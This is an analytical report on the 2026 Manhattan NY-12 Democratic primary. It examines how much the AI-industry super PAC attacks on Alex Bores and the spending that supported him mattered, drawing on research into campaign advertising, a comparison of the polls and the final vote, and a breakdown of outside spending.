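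Political scientists create a comparison group by choosing at random who gets an ad or a visit from a campaign. The two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a later difference between them measures the effect of the ad or visit.

The best-known summary of this research, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Effects of Persuasive Contact in General Elections* (2018), combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones and estimated that the average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. Most of these experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail. Effects sometimes appeared when campaigns contacted people long before an election and researchers measured the result immediately, but they had faded by election day.

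Kalla and Broockman did find persuasive effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. Most people in a general election vote for their party's candidate whatever the ads claim, but primary candidates all belong to the same party and many voters know little about any of them, so a new fact can matter more. Advertising in New York's 12th district is therefore more promising than the headline result of zero would suggest, particularly since more than half of the people in Public Policy Polling's survey had no opinion of Bores.

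Television ads can also move people quickly, but the effect may not last. In early 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's reelection campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues randomize when its ads started in 18 of the state's media markets and how heavily they ran. The campaign spent about $2 million, close to what Think Big had spent on Bores by March 2026, though spread over a far larger population. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports that the heaviest advertising raised Perry's support by about 5 points in the week it aired, and that the effect had nearly disappeared within a week or two.

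If the effects of ads against Bores faded at that rate, the ads from December and January would have had little influence on the polls in late February. Think Big kept buying ads, so some were always recent. But if the effects faded, any support Bores lost in February could also have returned long before June.

John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighboring counties in different television markets, which saw different numbers of ads. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022) found much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. The ads worked mainly by changing people's minds rather than by getting more of a candidate's supporters to vote. These findings fit the idea that ads matter most when voters know little, though the study covered general elections, not primaries.

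A single ad usually has very little effect. In 2016 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 presidential campaign ads to about 34,000 people in 59 experiments, and on average an ad changed vote choice by less than 1 point (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, 2020). *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, used campaigns' own tests of 617 ads, with more than 500,000 respondents. It found that some ads worked better than others, but that it was hard to predict which. So the fact that the Palantir ad sounds devastating in a Democratic primary isn't strong evidence that it was.

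Richard Lau, Lee Sigelman and Ivy Brown Rovner reviewed 111 studies in *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (2007). They found that negative campaigning tended to be more memorable, but found no good evidence that it was an effective way to win votes. Attack ads would therefore be expected to produce high recall of bad news about Bores whether or not they were changing votes.

In a race with several candidates, an attack can also help a candidate who took no part in it. Vincenzo Galasso, Tommaso Nannicini and Salvatore Nunnari ran a field experiment during an Italian mayoral election and a survey experiment about a fictional one. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (2023) reports that the main beneficiary was the third candidate, who was neither attacking nor under attack. In the survey experiment, the negative ad reduced support for the attacker but not for the target.

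Leading the Future wasn't a candidate, so it couldn't lose votes for running attack ads. Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov found in a 2012 experiment that attacks from an unknown outside group were more effective overall than the same attacks from a candidate, because they caused less backlash. This advantage may shrink when voters learn who is paying. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found in 2013 that people supported an attacked candidate more after seeing information about the group's donors. Bores talked constantly about Leading the Future's donors, which this research suggests was sensible.

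None of these experiments tested eleven weeks of television, digital ads and mail against one candidate in a crowded House primary. Fox (2026), in *After super PAC’s ad blitz, Hamawy internal poll puts him in the lead*, reported that Adam Hamawy rose from 5% to 19% in private polls in New Jersey after a super PAC advertised for him. That 14-point rise is far larger than most experiments would suggest, but there was no comparison group. Introducing an unknown candidate is also a different task from attacking a candidate.

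### How large the effect could have been

The ratings of Bores and Lasher allow a rough estimate. Suppose the ads caused the whole 10-point difference in their unfavorable ratings in Public Policy Polling's survey. If nobody who disliked Bores planned to vote for him, his 20% came from the other 81% of respondents, so he had about 25% of them. Had the extra 10% not disliked him and voted like the rest, he would have gained

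0.10 × 25% = 2.5 points

The ads could have cost him more votes than this if they targeted people who were especially likely to support him, or if they cost him votes among people who didn't come to dislike him. They could also have cost him fewer, because some of the difference surely had other causes and the attacks may have won him a few votes through name recognition or sympathy.

Based on this and the experiments, the attacks had most plausibly caused a loss of between zero and 3 points by late February. A small gain is also possible. A loss of 8 or 10 points would mean the ads had worked far better than most of the research suggests.

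The top three candidates in Public First's poll were within 2 points of each other, so a loss of even 3 points from the ads could have decided whether Bores was first or third. An effect that small could have gone undetected in every poll taken that month.

Later polls couldn't isolate the effect of the early ads either. By late March, according to Our Town, Bores had the endorsement of the city's largest public-employee union, and Lasher had stepped up his own mail and television ads after Michael Bloomberg endorsed him. Tom Allon, the publisher of City & State, thought a television series about John F. Kennedy Jr. was helping Schlossberg. Any of these could have changed the candidates' support as much as the attack ads did.

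### A test that would have measured it

Think Big could have measured the effect of its mail fairly easily. It would have taken a list of likely voters from the voter file, left out some households at random, and polled both groups a few days after the mail arrived. The difficulty is the number of interviews. To detect an effect of size d with the usual 80% chance, each group needs about

n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p) / d²

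interviews, where p is Bores's share.

| Effect on Bores's share | Interviews in each group, if he had about 20% |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,000 |
| 3 points | 2,800 |
| 2 points | 6,300 |

Detecting a 2-point effect would have taken more than 12,000 interviews in all, or about one for every nine people who voted in June. Polling the same people before and after the mailing would reduce that number, because their first answers explain much of the variation in their second ones. If the correlation between the two were 0.7, about half as many interviews would be needed, which is still far more than any published poll included.

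A cheaper method would have used election results instead of interviews. New York publishes results for small areas called election districts, so a group could have mailed its ads to a random half of them and compared Bores's share of the vote in the two halves. If it used 200 districts, and his share had a standard deviation of 6 points among otherwise similar ones, the standard error would be √(6² / 100 + 6² / 100) = 0.85 points, and the group could reliably detect an effect of about 2.4 points.

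A campaign can do something similar with digital ads by uploading a list of voters and withholding the ads from some of them at random. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues describe such an experiment with 2 million voters in the 2020 presidential election (*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*, 2023). They could measure turnout from public records, but not whom people voted for, because ballots are secret.

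Cable television would have been the hardest to test, because one congressional district doesn't contain enough separate cable areas to compare. But Think Big could have shown the Palantir ad to a random half of an online sample and asked everyone how they would vote. That would have measured only the immediate effect on people who were made to watch, but it would have been more informative than either network's topline poll numbers. If either Think Big or Jobs and Democracy PAC ran such a test, it didn't give Transformer the results.

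## What later polls and the vote showed

Bores and Lasher took the top two places in four of the five polls from May and June. Lasher won the primary and Bores came second. In late February, only the poll that Public First shared had put both of them in the top two.

### The polls from April to June

| Pollster | Sponsor | Dates | Likely voters | Lasher | Bores | Schlossberg | Conway | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
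| Honan Strategy Group | Grand Penn Community Alliance | April 16–22 | 300 | 28% | 19% | 20% | 9% | 23% |
| Hart Research Associates | Unclear | May 6–9 | 400 | 20% | 21% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| Tavern Research | Unclear | May 11–15 | 910 | 16% | 20% | 17% | 9% | 28% |
| GQR | Unclear | May 12–14 | 500 | 23% | 26% | 14% | 17% | Not separate |
| Emerson College | PIX11, a television station | May 16–17 | 425 | 22% | 20% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
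| Siena (voters 50 and over) | AARP New York | May 27–June 1 | 416 | 32% | 21% | 9% | 13% | 21% |

GQR had polled for Conway's campaign in the winter, and Hart had apparently polled for Bores's, so the same campaigns may have commissioned the two firms' May polls. Jewish Insider's *Polls show anti-Israel left ascendant in New York City congressional races* contrasted Emerson's result with other recent public and internal polls that had Bores narrowly ahead.

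Lasher led all three polls with a known sponsor, and none of those sponsors was a campaign or an AI group. Grand Penn Community Alliance wanted to know what voters thought about rebuilding Penn Station, and AARP, which represents older Americans, polled only people aged 50 and over. But sponsorship doesn't neatly explain the split, because Conway's campaign had no obvious reason to prefer Bores to Lasher. Most of the leads were also within their margins of error.

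GQR's two polls show the largest change. Between early March and mid-May, Bores rose from 11% to 26% and Lasher from 11% to 23%, while Schlossberg fell from 25% to 14%. Part of Bores's and Lasher's rise came from people making up their minds, since 80% of respondents chose one of the four main candidates in May, up from 63%. But among those who chose one of the four, Schlossberg's share dropped from 40% to 18%.

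Hart's polls changed much less. From March to May, Lasher went from 14% to 20%, Schlossberg from 22% to 17% and Bores from 19% to 21%. Only Lasher's gain was larger than chance would usually produce.

Bores's trend therefore differs by pollster. GQR had his support more than doubling. Every other pollster that surveyed the whole electorate between Public Policy Polling's survey and mid-May had him at 19% to 21%. If those firms were right, his share stayed about the same through ten more weeks of ads on both sides.

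Conway's support fell later, from 9% or 10% in most of the spring polls and 17% in GQR's to 6.1% in the vote.

Honan's April memo also complicates the earlier evidence that the attacks had hurt Bores's image, because its poll showed no particular image problem for him. In February and March, Bores's unfavorable rating was about 10 points higher than Lasher's. In Honan's poll, voters were evenly split on each man, with Bores at 42% favorable and 42% unfavorable and Lasher at 38% for each. Hart's March poll had put Lasher's unfavorable rating at 6%. A 32-point rise in five weeks is hard to believe, so the two firms probably asked the question differently.

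### The result

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Others | 2,187 | 2.0% |

Lasher won the primary by 4,303 votes, or 4.0 points, and won the seat in November. Schwalbe, whom most pollsters had treated as a minor candidate, beat Conway, who had spent $5.7 million by June 3, more than any other candidate. That comes to about $870 for each vote he received.

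Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably and carried many Upper East Side precincts that Bores had been expected to win. Lasher must have gained a lot of support on the East Side in four months, because in February Public Policy Polling had found 8% support for him there and 30% for Bores. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district, winning Kips Bay, Midtown and Hudson Yards.

Political consultant Hank Sheinkopf had predicted an advantage for Lasher in West Side Spirit's *Will NY-12's Democratic Primary Be Another Battle*. He said that mapmakers had tilted the district toward the West Side to suit Nadler, and that several East Side candidates would split their neighborhood's vote. That split would have affected the outcome only if Schlossberg's voters strongly preferred Bores to Lasher. If Schlossberg had dropped out and all his supporters had chosen one of the two, Bores would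 have needed 68% of them to win.

Evidence on age comes mostly from polls and neighborhoods, because ballots are secret. Siena's poll had Lasher 11 points ahead among people aged 50 and over. That age group cast 72% to 74% of the vote in the district's recent congressional primaries, according to an analysis that AARP commissioned. If it cast a similar share this time and voted as Siena found, Bores must have won easily among younger people to finish within 4 points. But older voters kept changing their minds after that poll. Conway had 13% of them in the poll, which would have given him more than 9% of the total vote even with no supporters under 50.

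The turnout figures also suggest that Public Policy Polling's February sample was slightly too young. People over 45 made up 70% of it, so those aged 50 and over must have made up less. An older sample would have lowered Bores's 20% by a point or two.

Emerson College Polling had Bores ahead of Lasher 27% to 19% among men and behind him 15% to 24% among women. Public Policy Polling had found almost the same difference between men and women in February.

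### The February polls and the result

The table compares the late-February polls with the vote. The poll figures are shares of respondents who named a candidate. The last row gives the average error across the four main candidates, in percentage points.

| Candidate | Public Policy Polling (shared by Public First) | Schoen Cooperman (Leading the Future) | GQR (Conway) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
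| Lasher | 27% | 9% | 16% | 38.9% |
| Bores | 29% | 17% | 16% | 34.9% |
| Schlossberg | 26% | 36% | 37% | 10.9% |
| Conway | 19% | 20% | 24% | 6.1% |
| Average miss | 11 | 22 | 21 | |

The poll that Public First shared missed the vote by about half as much as the other two. It was about as far off as Tavern's mid-May poll, which missed by 11 points on average. Emerson's poll missed by about 6 points and Honan's by about 8.

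Public Policy Polling had an advantage in this comparison because it offered only the four main candidates. But removing everyone else from the other polls and the vote doesn't help its rivals. The average miss becomes 13 points for Public Policy Polling, 23 for GQR and 25 for Schoen Cooperman.

A more serious problem is that a poll could do fairly well here just by showing a close race. A guess of 25% for each of the four candidates would have missed by 16 points on average, a smaller error than either Schoen Cooperman's or GQR's. Public Policy Polling's figures were not far from an even split, so its smaller miss is only modest evidence that the poll was good. Stronger evidence is that it picked out the two eventual leaders, although in the wrong order.

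The other two polls may still have been accurate when they were taken. All three firms measured support in late February or early March, when about a third of voters were undecided and before Bloomberg's money and most of the AI networks' money arrived. Some people change their minds over four months, and others vote tactically once they see who can win. Voters who supported Schlossberg in February but chose Lasher in June would make an accurate February poll look wrong.

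Undecided voters alone can't account for the change, whichever poll was right. Schlossberg and Conway had a combined 31% in Public Policy Polling's survey and 17% in the vote. If that survey was accurate and the same kinds of people voted, at least 14% of voters abandoned one of those two. On the same assumptions, at least 21% of voters left the candidate they had favored if Schoen Cooperman's poll was accurate, and at least 24% did if GQR's was.

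Enough voters could have switched to explain the gap between Schoen Cooperman's poll and the result. Schlossberg fell 11 points in GQR's polls by May, and he lost support in Hart's polls too. But Public Policy Polling's survey was closer to the result, which is some reason to think it was more accurate in February, at least on Lasher. Schoen Cooperman had Lasher at 6% two weeks after Nadler's endorsement, so he would have had to gain 33 points by June, compared with 20 from Public Policy Polling's 19%.

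The case is weaker for Bores, because he could really have had 11% in late February and then reached 35% with the help of $19 million in outside spending, the unions and the collapse of two famous rivals.

### The final spending

| Outside spending | By March 2 | By early June | By the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Bores | $0.6 million | $5.5 million | $19.3 million |
| Attacking Bores | $1.9 million | $4.2 million | $8.1 million |
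| Bloomberg-funded super PAC for Lasher | None known | $8.7 million | About $10 million |

The final figures for Bores come from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which summarizes a Verge article based on FEC data. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported matching figures of $19 million and $8 million three days after the vote. The final figure of $19.3 million is well above the $12 million that NOTUS gave that week, probably because the higher count includes more committees. Transformer's tracker for early June lists three committees supporting Bores: Jobs and Democracy PAC with $3.0 million, You Can Push Back with $1.9 million and Dream NYC with $0.6 million.

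In March, Bores's attackers had outspent his outside supporters by three to one. By the end, his supporters had outspent the attackers by more than two to one, but about 70% of the supporters' money came during roughly the last three weeks. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.9 million on the race as of June 9, just before early voting began, according to one of its filings.

Bloomberg's money arrived sooner. He eventually gave $10 million, twice the amount mentioned in Newser's *Bloomberg Plans to Dump Major Money in Key NYC House Race* (2026). The committee he funded, Stand for New York PAC (2026), reported spending $3.0 million by the end of March and another $5.7 million by June 3. By then, Lasher's outside supporters had spent more than Bores's, even without counting the money spent on attacking Bores.

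Outside groups had also spent about $2.0 million against Lasher by mid-June, according to *Micah Charles Lasher*, a page on an independent campaign finance site. *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) reports total outside spending of more than $39 million on the race, based on FEC records.

Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five ads in one commercial break during a June debate were about Bores. One of the two supporting him used a robotic voice that introduced itself as the AI super PAC trying to destroy him. Think Big's ad said corporate interests had "bought and sold" him, a new message that would have made little sense in January, before outside groups had spent millions supporting him. That money helped him answer the first attacks, but it also led Lasher and Schlossberg to attack him over his backers.

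### Endorsements and local organization

Most of the party establishment backed Lasher, including Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg. Two candidates who left the race, Liam Elkind and Erik Bottcher, also endorsed him. The larger unions backed Bores, including the state AFL-CIO, the city's teachers' union and District Council 37. So did Carolyn Maloney, who represented the East Side in Congress until Nadler beat her in 2022.

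The retail workers' union RWDSU (2026) called Bloomberg's $10 million "outrageous and shameful" and said he was the largest single donor in the race.

Walsh (2026) argues in *The New York City Race Where the Establishment Won* that Lasher won because of the Upper West Side's political clubs and its habit of voting, and that the press paid too much attention to AI. She cites the election analyst Michael Lange, who counted 38,340 early ballots in the district, about 36% of the final total. Almost half came from people over 65, and the Upper West Side outvoted the Upper East Side.

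That supports her argument about turnout, but a strong West Side vote can't explain why Lasher also won precincts on the East Side. Endorsements and Bloomberg's ads could have helped him in both places. The effects of local organization and outside money are also hard to separate, because voters whom a club reminded to vote had often seen the ads too.

### Whether AI money decided the race

Neither AI network could claim a clear win. Leading the Future's main target lost, perhaps partly because of its efforts, but the winner had co-sponsored the same law and, according to Axios, supported a moratorium on building data centers. Public First's preferred candidate lost despite a large advantage in AI money, although Carson had said beforehand that Lasher would be an acceptable winner.

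In his victory speech on election night, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Leading the Future did not claim credit for the loss. Asked about it, Josh Vlasto told Axios only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework for AI. On the morning of the vote, a spokesperson had blamed the other side for starting the spending war, saying that "Anthropic and its allies" had put $21 million into five "dark-money super PACs" for Bores (Janssen 2026, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*).

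The $21 million is close to the public totals, and would match them if Bores's supporters also paid for the $2.0 million against Lasher. But the claim about who started it is wrong for this race, because Think Big's ads began more than two months before Jobs and Democracy PAC's. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a tech trade group, made a broader version of the argument to Fortune, saying that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. That claim is about lobbying and doesn't change the order of the ads.

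In his concession speech, Bores told supporters that "we made a mark that won't soon be forgotten", according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). In West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is "the Fight of Our Time"* (2026), he called regulating AI "the fight of our time" and said he was disappointed but not discouraged. He did not blame the attacks in the parts of the speech that reporters quoted.

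Bores's ally Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, went further. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Calvin is right about the margin, but his claim about single digits is harder to check without a published poll from before the attacks.

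Bores could also have risen without a backlash. Lasher rose by about as much in GQR's polls and by more in Hart's, though neither AI network had targeted him. Lasher had the endorsements and Bloomberg's money, so the comparison can't rule out a backlash, but both men probably gained mostly because voters gave up on Schlossberg and learned who the two legislators were.

City & State named OpenAI among the night's winners, and Politico concluded that "Big Tech won the race", a verdict Walsh called bizarre. These judgments have some basis if the goal was to keep Bores out of Congress, but they are harder to defend if the goal was to weaken AI regulation. OpenAI itself had said it was staying out of the midterms. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called the result a draw.

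The attacks could still have decided who won. Bores lost by 4 points. If the voters he lost to the attacks split among the other candidates in the same proportions as the rest of the vote against him, a loss of about 2.5 points would have turned a narrow win into that defeat. An effect of that size is plausible for $8 million in negative advertising. But Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much, and their ads could have gained him at least as many votes as the attacks took away.

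Bloomberg's super PAC would also have decided the race if it moved 2,152 people, or 2% of those who voted, from Bores to Lasher. Nadler's endorsement could easily have decided it too. In a race this close, several things can each have been necessary for the result, so evidence that one mattered doesn't show that the others didn't.

AI spending against Bores looks less overwhelming when all the outside money is counted. Outside groups spent slightly more supporting him than the roughly $18 million that went to attacks on him and Bloomberg's support for Lasher. But Bores was at a disadvantage because the money supporting him came later. By early June, $5.5 million had been spent for him, compared with $12.9 million on the two efforts that helped Lasher.

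Kovacevich thinks both networks, not just Leading the Future, were partly trying to influence other politicians. Legislators could take either a warning or encouragement from Bores, who lost after $8 million in attacks but attracted $19 million in support. Any deterrent effect of the attacks would show up in the AI bills legislators introduce next, not in the Manhattan vote.
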